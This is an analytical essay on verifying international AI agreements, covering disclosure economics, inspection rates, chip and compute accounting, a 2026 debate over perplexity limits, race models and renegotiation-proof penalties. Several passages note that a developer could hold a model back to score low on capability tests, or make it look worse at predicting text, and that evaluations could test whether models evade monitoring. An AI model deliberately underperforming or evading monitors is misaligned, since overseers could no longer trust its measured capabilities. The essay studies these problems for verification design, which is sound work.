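States may also disclose evidence voluntarily. Sanford Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, and Paul Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, showed why sellers who can prove the quality of their goods may be unable to stay silent about it. The argument also applies to states that want to look strong.

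Suppose a state's capability is equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to 10, and the state can prove its level for free. If rivals assumed a silent state was average, they would treat it as a 5.5, so every state at 6 or above would reveal its level. The remaining silent states would be at levels 1 to 5, or 3 on average, so states at 4 and 5 would reveal theirs too. This continues until only a state at level 1 has nothing to gain by revealing its level, a process economists call *unravelling*.

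The chain of disclosures stops early if disclosing brings a loss. With a loss of 2, a state at level 5 nets 3 by revealing its level. If levels 1 to 4 stay silent, silence is worth 2.5, so the state at level 5 still discloses. A state at level 4 would net only 2, so it stays silent. For a government, the loss would include the secrets that the evidence gives away.

*Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (Dye 1985) gives another reason for silence, that evidence may not exist. If each state has proof of its level only half the time, and rivals cannot tell whether it has any, then states with proof that they are at levels 1 to 4 can stay silent and pass for states without proof. Rivals treat a silent state as being at about level 4.6. If evidence exists 90% of the time, only states at levels 1 and 2 can hide this way. A state could easily lack proof of its AI capabilities, because a government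 may not know how capable its own companies' latest models are.

Under a cap, the argument applies in reverse. Each state wants to appear to have fewer chips, so the state with the fewest should be the first to allow inspections, and each state that still refused would look more suspicious. But this requires states to prove that they have no more chips than they declare, which is hard. Honest states would also have a reason to refuse inspections, to protect military secrets.

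### How often inspectors must check

When states don't volunteer evidence, inspectors have to look for it. Checks are expensive, so economists have studied how to get honest reports with as few of them as possible. Robert Townsend's *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification* (1979) considers a lender who can see a borrower's profits only by paying for an audit. In the simplest version, the cheapest contract is ordinary debt. The borrower pays a fixed sum if it can, and the lender audits only if the borrower reports too little to pay. Under a cap, inspectors should likewise concentrate on states that declare little, since a cheating state would underreport.

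A treaty body might also have to allocate something scarce, such as a permit for one large supervised training run. *Optimal Allocation with Costly Verification* (Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman, 2014) studies how an authority should do this when it cannot charge the applicants. The best rule names a favoured applicant and a threshold. If no other applicant's claimed value, minus the cost of checking it, exceeds the threshold, the favoured applicant gets the permit without a check. Otherwise, the authority checks only the applicant with the highest claimed value net of that cost, and awards the permit if the claim is true.

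To see how often inspectors must check declarations under a cap, suppose a state gains g = 1 by declaring too few chips. Inspectors check its declaration with probability a, and a check exposes a false one 80% of the time. If they catch the state, it loses the gain and pays a penalty F. Honesty is the better choice if

(1 − 0.8a)g − 0.8aF ≤ 0, which means a ≥ g / (0.8(g + F)).

| Penalty F | Lowest check rate that deters lying |
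|---|---|
| 4 | 25% |
| 1 | 62.5% |
| 0.25 | 100% |
| 0.1 | Impossible |

With a penalty of 0.1, a state would lie even if it knew it would be inspected. To deter it, inspectors would have to check every declaration and expose at least 91% of the false ones. A large penalty greatly reduces the number of inspections needed, provided that other states would actually impose it.

The calculation assumes that inspectors keep to the announced rate. *Inspection Games* (Rudolf Avenhaus, Bernhard von Stengel and Shmuel Zamir, 2002), a survey of research on arms control and auditing, explains why this matters. Inspectors who expect honest declarations are tempted to save money by skipping checks, and once they do, the state is tempted to lie.

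Suppose F is 4, a check costs the inspecting side 0.1, and exposing a false declaration is worth 2.5 to it. If the inspectors decide each time whether a check is worthwhile, they check 25% of declarations, and 5% of declarations are false. At that rate of lying, the expected benefit of a check equals its cost (0.05 × 0.8 × 2.5 = 0.1). If the treaty requires them to check slightly more than 25%, the state stops lying. A public lottery could choose which declarations to check, so that neither side has to trust the other's discretion.

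Fixed quotas of inspections work badly. Melvin Dresher analysed this problem for arms control in 1962. Suppose a treaty allows one inspection a year, which always detects a violation, and F is again 4. If inspectors use it in the first half of the year, the state can cheat safely in the second. Their best strategy is to inspect in the first half with probability 1/6 and otherwise wait, but the state can still gain 1/6 on average by cheating. If each half instead had an independent 20% chance of an inspection, the state would gain nothing on average by cheating, and inspectors would make only 0.4 inspections a year on average. The three inspections a year that Moscow offered in 1963, and the seven that Washington wanted, were fixed quotas.

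Inspectors also make mistakes. Suppose they check every declaration, 2% of declarations are false, and the checks catch 80% of false declarations but wrongly fault 5% of honest ones. Inspectors would then correctly expose 1.6% of all declarations and wrongly fault 4.9%, so about three quarters of their accusations would be mistaken. That share rises as deterrence improves, because there are fewer real violations. A treaty therefore needs a second, more careful check between an accusation and a penalty.

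### What inspectors could establish about AI

Before anyone can check an AI agreement, the parties have to turn its aims into specific claims. This step is central to *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), which Chinese and Western researchers wrote together and the Safe AI Forum published on 24 November. They discuss three complementary approaches, based on oversight, proof and infrastructure, and say that the methods vary in maturity.

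| Claim | Evidence that could support it | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| We hold this many AI chips | Inspectors' counts, cameras, makers' sales records | Chips that nobody declared |
| No training run exceeded the cap | Records of computing jobs, repeats of sampled jobs, limits on connections between chips | Few places where both sides would trust the check |
| Our model scored this on the test | Tests inside a protected part of a processor | A low score may be deliberate |
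| We did not do this research | Interviews and whistleblowers | Research can leave few physical traces |
| We intend to comply | Acts that a cheat would find costly | Intentions can change |

Counting chips is the most mature of these checks, and most of the others depend on it. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, thought that if states let inspectors in, they could immediately start counting the chips in declared data centres and installing cameras to check that none leave. Timing chips' responses to servers around the world could also show where the chips are without requiring visits, but this method needs better protection against tampering.

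Scher and Thiergart propose tracking chips from the factory rather than searching for secret data centres, because only a few companies make the chips, while a developer can split one training run across many sites. They warn that, because runs can be split this way, monitors may have to watch sites with as few as 5,000 chips.

Undeclared sites were also the weak point of early nuclear inspections, which concentrated on the facilities that states had declared. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* finds that these inspections repeatedly missed secret facilities. Iraq came close to building a bomb despite being inspected. Governments then strengthened the system, partly by making it easier for inspectors to investigate suspect sites, and the strongest version has had no known major failure. That record is encouraging but not conclusive, because only a few states are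 known to have attempted serious violations and a successful one might still be secret.

**Computing power.** Once inspectors know how many chips a state has, they can ask how the state used them. A training run of 10²⁶ operations, a common benchmark in AI regulation, would take about 70 million chip-hours on Nvidia's H100s running at 40% of their rated speed. A site with 100,000 of these chips could finish it in about a month. If inspectors can account for 95% of the site's chip-hours, the state would need about 19 months to complete such a run with the remaining 5%. Reaching a cap of 10²⁵ operations would take only about two months, so a lower cap requires more complete records.

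To test the records, inspectors could repeat some of the jobs and compare the results. If a forbidden run made up 1% of the jobs on the list, repeating 300 at random would have a 95% chance of including part of it. But repeating a job exposes its code and data, so this would have to happen in a data centre that both sides trust not to leak them, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order".

Another method limits chips by slowing the connections between groups of them, so that each group can answer users' questions but cannot efficiently join a large training run. Scher and Thiergart thought this would need only minor changes to existing technology and no access to code. A different method attaches a tamper-resistant processor to each chip to compare the chip's memory with the declared work. Scher and Thiergart estimated that engineers could design and test one version in under two years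 and then fit it to existing chips.

**Test results.** Protected processors can run a test that both sides have approved without showing either side the other's secrets, and can confirm that the model under test is the one in use. Scher and Thiergart doubted that existing chips were secure enough to withstand a determined state. Even a perfectly secure test can prove only that a model has an ability, not that it lacks one. After a poor score, the developer may have held the model back, or the testers may not have known how to get the best out of it.

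The same limit applies to cryptographic proofs, which Dong's *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* counts among the tools already available. Such a proof can show that a declared run followed the rules, but it cannot rule out another run elsewhere.

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) describe a coalition led by the United States and China that would restrict dangerous AI research as well as the scale of training. Research on better methods may need only a small team and modest computing power, so the best evidence of it would probably come from people. Scher and Thiergart rate interviews and whistleblower programmes as likely to be effective, with strong precedents. These would work less well in a country where employees expect to go to prison for speaking to foreigners.

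**Intentions.** Inspectors can't verify what a government plans to do next year. The closest substitute is for the state to take a step that would hurt it more if it planned to cheat. Suppose a state slows the connections between its chips. It loses 1 unit of benefit if it intends to comply, and 4 if it intends to use the chips for a secret training run. If joining the agreement is worth 3 units, only the honest state will accept the change. A later government may have other plans, but it would start without the fast connections.

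Researchers disagree about how soon these methods could be ready. In late 2024, Scher and Thiergart judged that most of them needed years of development. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Verification for International AI Governance* reaches a more optimistic conclusion, that states could verify rules on AI in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort, even on pessimistic technical and political assumptions.

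Neither forecast has had a real test, because no government has built such a system for a treaty. In July 2026 leading figures from all the major AI developers asked the American government to support work on tools for pacing AI, according to Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*. Four months later Shih and colleagues still thought more research and testing were needed to find arrangements that both countries would accept. Two governments that wanted a treaty now would have to rely mostly on inspectors, interviews and records.

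The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) notes that the European Union, the United States and China already require developers to report on their systems' abilities, but warns that such self-reports cannot replace outside checks.

### The argument over perplexity

In late 2026 two AI companies argued in public about whether *perplexity* could show that a developer had held back. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. A model that gave every correct next word a probability of one half would have a perplexity of 2, and a better model would score lower. Researchers often use its logarithm, called loss. They measure it after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from large amounts of text.

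On 22 November Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist of OpenAI, published his company's loss figures and proposed common limits based on "perplexity and other measurements". Developers would promise not to cross a limit until they could better understand and monitor their models. On 30 November Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run the company, backed the idea in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it. The proposal concerns companies, but a treaty between states would also have to settle these three questions.

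One objection is that companies' scores are not directly comparable, because they are averaged over tokens, the pieces in which models read text. Davidmanheim (2026) notes that Anthropic's Claude models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's models (*OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*). If two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 100, the one that divides it into 100 tokens scores 1.0 per token and the one that divides it into 125 scores 0.8. Dividing by the number of letters instead easily fixes this. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) think a third party could fairly easily compile a shared set of test passages (*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*).

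Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, raised a deeper problem on 4 December. Kaplan (2026) writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss is an excellent research tool but does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model learns skills such as writing code and solving science problems. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports Kaplan's figures for four OpenAI models. The capability score comes from Anthropic's version of an index that combines many tests.

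| Model | Loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.88 | 137 |

A limit at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which was more capable. Kaplan's explanation is that a model's loss tends to indicate its minimum capability but not its maximum. Perplexity is therefore a poor measure for enforcing a cap. A low loss is good evidence that a developer has a strong model, but compliance requires showing that the model is weak enough, and a high loss is poor evidence of that.

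A loss limit would also change what developers do. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) summarises Anthropic's concern that companies would get more out of reinforcement learning, which has its own safety problems, and use the wait to find better training methods. Larsen and colleagues add that unused methods could leak to rivals, or let a company that broke the limit catch up quickly. They also warn that a developer could make its model look worse at predicting text without making it much less useful. Auditors would have to read the training code and data, and perhaps train the model a little further to reveal any hidden ability.

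Even so, Larsen and colleagues support a limit on perplexity if a reasonable third party judges compliance. They think it would slow progress somewhat and that developers could amend the standard as its flaws appeared. This argument is more persuasive for companies that want the limit to work than for rival states, because a government that may be exploiting a flaw would have to agree to fix it.

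Kaplan would replace the single limit with several measures, including a capability score taken after all training, tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and an estimate of how much AI is speeding up AI research. A capability score covers reinforcement learning, but a developer can lower it by holding a model back. Davidmanheim thinks most other plausible measures would be easier to manipulate than perplexity. To address this, Kaplan proposes placing outside auditors inside the companies to examine unreleased models. That would bring back the access problem that a single published number seemed to avoid.

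Better training methods also undermine limits on computing power, as Daley warned. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the state of the art, took less than 10²⁶ operations to train. A cap at that level would have allowed them.

Both companies published their loss figures voluntarily, and Kaplan described his as a response in kind. Days earlier, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) had called on Anthropic and others to follow OpenAI's example. This looks a little like unravelling, although reciprocity would also explain it. No limit yet depended on the figures, so a low loss could only make a company look good. Once a low loss can halt a training run, the same companies will have a reason to report a higher loss.

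## Does sharing information about capabilities reduce risk?

Sharing information about capabilities can make a race safer or more dangerous, depending on how states react to what they learn. In mechanism design, the designer elicits truthful reports from states so that agreed rules can use them to produce a good outcome. If states publish their capabilities without agreeing on any limits, no such rules exist, and each state uses what it learns in its own interest. A government that finds its rival close behind may decide to skip safety work.

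### Trading safety for speed

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, model two states racing to build a powerful and dangerous technology, such as advanced AI. Each has a capability x, equally likely to be anything from 0 to μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Safety work slows a state down, so its performance is k = x − s. State 1 wins with probability

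e^(mk₁) / (e^(mk₁) + e^(mk₂)).

The number m is the *decisiveness* of the race, or how much a lead in performance improves the chance of winning. At m = 0, each side has a 50% chance of winning regardless of who leads. A side with a lead of 0.1 wins 62% of the time at m = 5 and 88% of the time at m = 20.

The winner then deploys the technology. It works with probability s, and otherwise causes a disaster that harms both states equally. A state values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0 and its rival's safe victory at 1 − η, where η is the *enmity* between them. State 1's expected payoff is

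s₁ × Pr(1 wins) + (1 − η) × s₂ × Pr(2 wins).

Suppose the two states know that they are equally capable, and both choose safety level s. If one of them cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by mε/4, and winning instead of losing is worth ηs. But the cut also makes its own technology more dangerous when it wins, which happens half the time, so its expected payoff falls by ε/2. The two effects balance at s = 2/(ηm), or at full safety if this is above 1. With η = 0.9 and m = 5, each state chooses a safety level of 44%, and the race ends in disaster 56% of the time. With m = 10, the risk is 78%.

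A wide gap has the opposite effect. At m = 5, a leader ahead by 0.92 can choose full safety. The laggard risks a safety level of only 35%, but it wins just 21% of the time, so the risk of disaster falls to about 13%.

In this basic version, only the winner can cause a disaster. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that the risk rises when the loser's tests can cause one too, partly because each state gets less of the benefit of its own caution.

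### Close rivals and distant ones

When states disclose their capabilities, some learn that they are far apart and others that they are close. The effects of these two discoveries are easiest to compare in a perfectly decisive race, where the better performer always wins. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) solved that case for teams building AI.

If each team knows only its own capability x, it chooses safety x/(1 + η), up to a maximum of 1. If capabilities are public, the leader's safety depends on its lead Δ, and equals Δ/η up to the same maximum. With any more safety than that, the laggard would gain by cutting its own safety just enough to overtake. At maximum enmity (η = 1), this gives:

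| Leader's capability | Laggard's capability | Risk if each knows only its own | Risk if both are public |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.4 | 40% | 20% |
| 1.2 | 1.0 | 40% | 80% |

In general, publishing capabilities lowers the risk only if the laggard has less than 1/(1 + η) of the leader's capability, where η is the level of enmity. At maximum enmity (η = 1), this threshold is half the leader's capability.

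With η = 1 and μ = 2, the average risk across all pairs of teams that might meet is 33% when capabilities are private and 42% when they are public. The risk is zero when teams do not know even their own capabilities, because a team that cannot tell whether cutting corners would change the result has little reason to do it. Armstrong and colleagues concluded that information increases the risk.

They acknowledge that their formulas qualify this. With η = 0.5 and μ = 1, the risk is 56% when capabilities are private and 42% when they are public. A laggard that minds losing less is less willing to take risks to avoid it, so the leader can maintain full safety with a smaller lead.

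### Does decisiveness change the answer?

Emery-Xu and colleagues add luck to the race and reach a more favourable view of disclosure. They conclude that public information is more dangerous than private information only when the race is highly decisive. In their main illustration, with η = 0.9 and μ = 1.44, the two cases change places at m = 6. Their formulas give these risks of disaster:

| Decisiveness | Nobody knows any capability | Each state knows its own | Both are public |
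|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1% | 40% | 39% |
| 10 | 11% | 47% | 52% |
| No limit | 20% | 49% | 49% |

In this example, decisiveness affects the risk more than whether information is private or public, which never changes it by more than a few percentage points.

The column for private information also appears to contain an error. If both states were certain to have the same capability, there would be nothing to hide, and all three cases should give the same answer. At maximum enmity that answer is s = 2/m, but the published formula for private information gives about 1.39/m. It therefore overstates the risk of secrecy unless the race is perfectly decisive. Solving the game numerically at m = 5 gives a risk of roughly 30% instead of 40%, so secrecy would be safer than disclosure there too. Disclosure can still help, but the support for that comes from wide gaps and low enmity, and this example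 does not show that low decisiveness is enough.

Historical cases from Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that revealing capabilities can either prevent a race or speed one up. In 1957 Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". The US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States built missiles in a hurry. By 1961 it had 40 intercontinental missiles and learned that the Soviet Union had only 4. Credible disclosure might have prevented that race. Sputnik had the opposite effect. The launch showed the United States that it was narrowly behind, and President Eisenhower sped up a satellite programme that he had given low priority.

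In both cases, a government reacted to what it believed about a rival. But missile counts and launch dates measure speed, and are weak evidence of whether anyone cut back on safety.

A wide gap between rivals may be risky too. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) studies when states deploy a technology before learning how to reduce its risks. According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, an earlier version of that work found that a wider gap lowers the risk when enmity is low but raises it when enmity is high. If that is right, telling a bitter rival that it is far behind could raise the risk.

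### When states can respond to each other

In these two models, each side chooses its safety level only once, so neither side can reward the other for holding back or punish it for speeding up. More recent models allow such responses, which gives information a further use.

Learning promptly about a rival's progress can limit the lead that the rival builds by cheating in secret, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model of two firms. If the safe pace is half the maximum speed and the news takes 12 months to arrive, the cheating firm gains a lead equal to six months of development at full speed. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could shorten the delay by letting an outside evaluator, such as the research organisation METR, follow their internal progress.

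Faster news is not always better, however. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, consider firms that each decide when to stop development for good, and that learn of a rival's stop only after a delay. Each firm also fears that its rival may be a type that never stops. In one of their numerical examples, a firm puts only about an 8% chance on its rival being willing to stop. If the unit of time is a year, the results are:

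| Average delay before a stop becomes known | What can happen |
|---|---|
| More than about 2.3 years | Both may stop at once, or both may race until disaster |
| Between about 7 months and 2.3 years | Both race until disaster |
| Less than about 7 months | Stopping first becomes worthwhile, so two willing firms no longer always race until disaster |

When news of a rival's actions arrives slowly, waiting to see whether it has stopped is dangerous, so a firm may as well stop on the agreed date. Somewhat faster news makes waiting less dangerous and therefore tempting, but if both firms wait, neither stops. With very fast news, a firm can stop first and expect a willing rival to follow soon. Even then, two willing firms may fail to stop, and the chance of failure is guaranteed to be small only if they trust each other much more than in this example. The example assumes a technology so dangerous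 that a disaster is expected after about a year of racing, so the exact delays mean little. The order of the three results is more informative, because it shows that a modest improvement in monitoring could make matters worse.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) also has a mixed result. In its model of a race to artificial general intelligence, verifying research slows the race during development but makes the final breakout stage less stable.

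### What an agreement should disclose

Under an agreement that binds conduct, states can use information that would be dangerous in an open race. In the earlier example of two equally capable states, with η = 0.9 and m = 5, each chooses 44% safety without an agreement and expects a payoff of 0.24. If both commit to full safety, each expects 0.55. But a state that secretly cuts its safety to 81% while its rival keeps the agreement expects 0.61, so the agreement needs evidence about safety work. Once monitors can enforce a minimum level of safety, neither state can respond to news that the race is close by cutting safety below that level.

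Monitors could verify compliance without revealing which state is ahead. They could report whether a state had carried out the required tests, stayed under the cap or stopped a training run, and leave out how well its best model performed. If the treaty's terms had to depend on capability, a confidential mediator could use that information without passing all of it on. In practice, information about compliance and capability could not be fully separated, because inspectors who check safety work may also learn about military capabilities.

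Some bargains depend on how far the leading state is ahead. In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) analyse a pact in which the leader shares other technical discoveries and the laggard gives up one kind of technology. They find that when technological leadership is very valuable, such a pact can prevent a race only if the gap is neither too small nor too large. Before signing, the states would have to know roughly how large the gap is.

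An agreement that only shares information has no minimum level of safety to fall back on, so it has to be more careful about what it reveals. Suppose a trusted evaluator publishes the two capabilities only when the gap is wide enough for publication to reduce the risk. Armstrong and colleagues do not consider such a rule, but their model can be extended to it:

| What the states learn | Risk with η = 1, μ = 2 | Risk with η = 0.5, μ = 1 |
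|---|---|---|
| Only their own capability | 33% | 56% |
| Both capabilities, if the gap is wide | 36% | 40% |
| Both capabilities, always | 42% | 42% |

Partial disclosure beats full disclosure in both examples, though only slightly in the second. It beats secrecy only when enmity is lower. The rule is weakened because states also learn from silence. Those that hear nothing realise they are close, and at maximum enmity they cut their safety level from x/2 to x/3.

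### The missing evidence

The closest evidence about behaviour comes from a laboratory. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that falling behind led participants to make unsafe choices. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) describes a similar race game, played by language models, in which a safe choice moves a company forward by 1 and an unsafe choice by 1.5. Each unsafe choice also adds to the risk that the company loses everything it has earned.

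Falling behind could push real developers in the same direction. But in the game a failure ruins only the company that took the risk, whereas the theory concerns disasters that harm everyone. To test disclosure itself, an experiment would also have to vary what the players know about each other.

Even the basic quantities are unknown for real AI races. Emery-Xu and colleagues concede that decisiveness is hard to measure, and suggest inferring it from how confident governments and scientists sound about rapid progress. But this confidence is a weak guide because it may be hype or an attempt to discourage rivals. A proper test of whether sharing information reduces risk would need records of what each developer believed about its rivals' unreleased models, how much safety work it did, and whether it changed course when it learned the truth. The loss figures that OpenAI and Anthropic published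 in late 2026 could provide a small test, but only if the companies also disclosed how much safety work they did before and after publication.

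## Would penalties survive renegotiation?

A state that catches its rival cheating may prefer not to punish it. If the penalty for a secret training run is that both states start racing, the victim suffers along with the offender. The offender can propose that they overlook the incident and return to the pause, which would be better for both than racing. The penalty therefore does little to deter a state that expects to be forgiven.

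The condition for a credible restart in the monitored-pause example applies only to a victim acting alone, so the two states might still prefer to call off the race together. Gan excludes that possibility by assuming a state cannot stop once it has broken out, which leaves no pause to return to.

### Threats that nobody wants to cancel

Economists study such threats in repeated games, where the same players face the same choice period after period. A threat passes the usual test if no player would back out alone when the time came to carry it out. Permanent racing after a breakout passes, because a state whose rival is racing does best to race too.

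Farrell and Maskin (1989), in *Renegotiation in Repeated Games*, considered this too lenient for players who can talk to each other. If two states once believed that they could sustain a pause, it is hard to see why one breakout should make them give it up for good. Their stricter test compares what an agreement prescribes after different histories, such as one with a breakout and one without. Let Vᵢ(h) be the payoff that state i expects after history h if everyone follows the agreement from then on. An agreement is *weakly renegotiation-proof* if it passes the usual test and there are no two histories h and h′ with

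Vᵢ(h) > Vᵢ(h′) for every state i.

Penalties survive renegotiation only if there are no two histories, h and h′, such that every state does better after h than after h′. If there were, the states would all gain after h′ by behaving as if h had happened instead. Douglas Bernheim and Debraj Ray published the same condition independently in 1989.

Even an agreement to race in every period, whatever happens, is weakly renegotiation-proof, because its plan never changes and so contains nothing better to switch to. Farrell and Maskin therefore define a *strongly* renegotiation-proof agreement as one for which no weakly renegotiation-proof alternative is better for everyone at any point, though some games have no such agreement.

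### Making the offender do penance

The monitored-pause payoffs can illustrate both tests if the states earn them in every period, although Gan's own game is not repeated. Each state gets 2.5 a period if both pause, 1.0 if both race, 3.2 if it advances alone and 0.6 if it pauses alone. Suppose also that each state learns at the end of a period what the other did, and leave out the cost of monitoring. The *discount factor* δ is the value today of a payoff of 1 in the next period.

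If a breakout leads to permanent racing, the offender gains 0.7 at once and loses 1.5 in every later period. The threat deters it if

0.7 ≤ 1.5δ/(1 − δ), which means δ ≥ 0.7/2.2 = 0.32.

Even a rather impatient government would comply. But once the race began, each state would get 1.0 instead of 2.5, so both would want to forgive the violation, and the agreement therefore fails the weak test.

Now suppose the offender does penance for one period, holding back while the victim advances, and then both return to the pause. The offender gains 0.7 from the breakout and loses 2.5 − 0.6 = 1.9 one period later, so the penance deters a breakout if δ ≥ 0.7/1.9 ≈ 0.37. The victim has no reason to cancel the penance, because it gets 3.2 during that period instead of the 2.5 it would get from the pause.

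The offender must also be willing to accept the penance. If it refused and advanced, it would get 1.0 in that period instead of 0.6, but it would still owe the penance in the next. It would gain 0.4 now and lose 1.9 later, so it accepts if δ is at least 0.21. Any government patient enough to be deterred would therefore also accept the penance. The arrangement passes the strong test as well, since no other way of playing the game would give both states more.

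Farrell and Maskin credit Eric van Damme with showing that, in a two-player prisoner's dilemma, renegotiation doesn't make cooperation any harder to sustain. The gap between 0.32 and 0.37 arises only because the penance lasts exactly one period. A public lottery that sometimes extended the penance would close the gap.

Penalties that survive renegotiation are harder to find in other conflicts. Farrell and Maskin's general condition requires a punishment that leaves the offender with less than the agreement gives it, even if the offender responds as well as it can, and leaves the victim with at least as much as before. In their example of two firms that compete on price, a deal that maximises joint profits meets this condition only if each firm gets almost a third of those profits, because a firm with a smaller share has too little to lose. *A Note on Renegotiation in Repeated Games* (Guenther,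 Kuzmics and Salomon, 2018) identifies a faulty step in the proof that the condition is sufficient and repairs it with slightly more demanding conditions. The penance example does not rely on that step, because the inequalities above establish the result directly.

Payments could weaken the penance. The two states together get 3.8 while it lasts and 5.0 when both pause, so both could gain if the offender paid the victim to skip it. The victim would accept anything above 0.7, and the offender would pay up to 1.9. If they settled halfway, at 1.3, the payment would deter a breakout only if δ was at least 0.54. If the offender could bargain the payment down to 0.7, cheating would always be worthwhile, because the offender would gain 0.7 now and pay the same amount later. A two-period penance would raise the minimum the victim would accept, and would deter a breakout even if the offender could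 bargain the payment down to that minimum, provided δ was at least 0.62.

Governments patient enough to keep an AI agreement might also take longer to reach one. James Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, models states that first bargain over a deal and then have to enforce it. Caring more about the future makes the deal easier to enforce, but it also gives each state more reason to hold out for better terms, since it puts more weight on the years it will live under them.

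### When there is no next period

Penance works only if other states can still punish the offender after it cheats. The most serious objection to applying repeated games to AI is that a state whose breakout gave it a decisive lead would have no reason to hold back and let its victim catch up.

Suppose a breakout has some chance of being decisive, in which case the offender collects 3.2 in every later period. Otherwise it faces the agreed penalty. With δ = 0.9, the penalties work up to these limits:

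| Penalty if the breakout is not decisive | Highest chance of a decisive breakout at which it still deters |
|---|---|
| One period of penance | 13% |
| Five periods of penance | 47% |
| Fourteen periods of penance | 64% |
| Permanent racing | 65% |

A long penance deters almost as well as permanent racing, and the victim would want to enforce it, though beyond fourteen periods the offender would rather race than submit. But a victim that advanced alone for fourteen periods might gain a decisive lead, and the offender would then doubt that the pause would ever resume. Short penances are more believable, but they need much better monitoring. A one-period penance would work only if monitors stopped about 87% of breakouts in time. With a 12-month response window, this takes about 0.17 findings a month, three times the rate that the states in Gan's example would pay for.

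In Gan's example, this kind of penance also adds to the danger that the treaty was meant to reduce, because a lone advance doubles the chance of catastrophe. A better design would take something from the offender, such as chips or compensation, without letting the victim advance. The victim would still have to do at least as well as under the pause, or it would be tempted to forgive the offender.

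### Agreements among many states

With more states, a penalty can hurt many innocent parties at once. In *A Theory of International Cooperation*, Barrett (1998) studied this in a model of environmental treaties. If z states cooperate, each of them gets dz − c, and every other state gets bz. Here c is the cost of cooperating, b is the benefit each cooperating state brings to a state that does not cooperate, and d is the benefit it brings to one that does, with d ≥ b.

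After a violation, the offender must cooperate alone for one period while the other members stop. Each punisher then gets b. If they forgave the offender, all m members would cooperate and each would get dm − c. The members therefore carry out the punishment only if

b ≥ dm − c, which means m ≤ (b + c)/d.

If b = d = 1 and c = 3.5, each member of a four-member treaty gets 0.5 from cooperating and 1 from punishing, so the threat to punish is credible. With ten members, each would get 6.5 from cooperating. They would never give that up to punish one offender, and because the offender knows this, the threat would not deter it. The treaty can therefore have at most four members, however many states would benefit from a larger one.

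Barrett concludes that the whole world can fully cooperate only when the total gains from doing so are small. Depending on the problem, full cooperation can fail with as few as three countries or hold with 200. He also finds that a strong norm of keeping treaties would not help much, because a state that keeps its treaties can still decline to join one.

The pessimistic conclusion depends on every other member punishing the offender. Suppose instead that only three of the ten states in the example stop cooperating for a period, while the offender and the other six continue. Each punisher gets 7 instead of 6.5, so it prefers to punish. The offender gets 3.5 instead of 6.5. If δ is at least 0.83, that loss is enough to deter a violation that gains the offender 2.5, and all ten states can cooperate. *Renegotiation-Proof Climate Agreements with Full Participation* (Asheim and Holtsmark, 2009)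 proves a more general result for countries that can choose any level of emissions. If they are patient enough, a weakly renegotiation-proof agreement can always achieve an efficient outcome, so a treaty can be both broad and ambitious.

The weak test may not be enough to show this. In the example, the six bystanders each lose 3 during the punishment, while the three punishers gain only 0.5 each, so the bystanders would have good reason to press or pay the punishers to relent. Farrell and Maskin had a similar reason for doubting that their concepts suited games with more than two players, since smaller groups could renegotiate among themselves.

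The theory has also found little support in the laboratory. In *The Theory of Full International Cooperation*, Helland and Hovi (2004) tested two of its predictions: that more players cooperate when cooperating costs more, and that the number who cooperate does not depend on the size of the group. They designed the experiment to match Barrett's assumptions closely and found very little support for either prediction. Governments may not reason as the model assumes, which could make real treaties either stronger or weaker than it suggests. The two-player results are more relevant to an AI pause between two leading powers.

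### Ruling out bad equilibria

A credible penance makes cooperation possible but not certain. Mutual racing is still an equilibrium in both Gan's game and the repeated version, so neither achieves full implementation, which requires every equilibrium to produce the intended outcome.

Eric Maskin found a condition that any fully implementable rule must meet, now known as *Maskin monotonicity*. Suppose the drafters want outcome A in some circumstances. If circumstances change but no outcome rises above A in any state's ranking, the drafters must still want A. The plans that led to A were an equilibrium because no state could gain by departing from them. The change gives no state a new reason to depart, so the same plans will still lead to A, even if the drafters now want something else. With three or more parties, the condition is also nearly sufficient.

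For example, drafters might want to extend a pause if tests show that new models are dangerous and to end it if they are safe. If the leader wants to end the pause in both cases and the follower wants to extend it in both, no mechanism can give the right result every time. A mechanism can do so only if the test results change how at least one government ranks the options.

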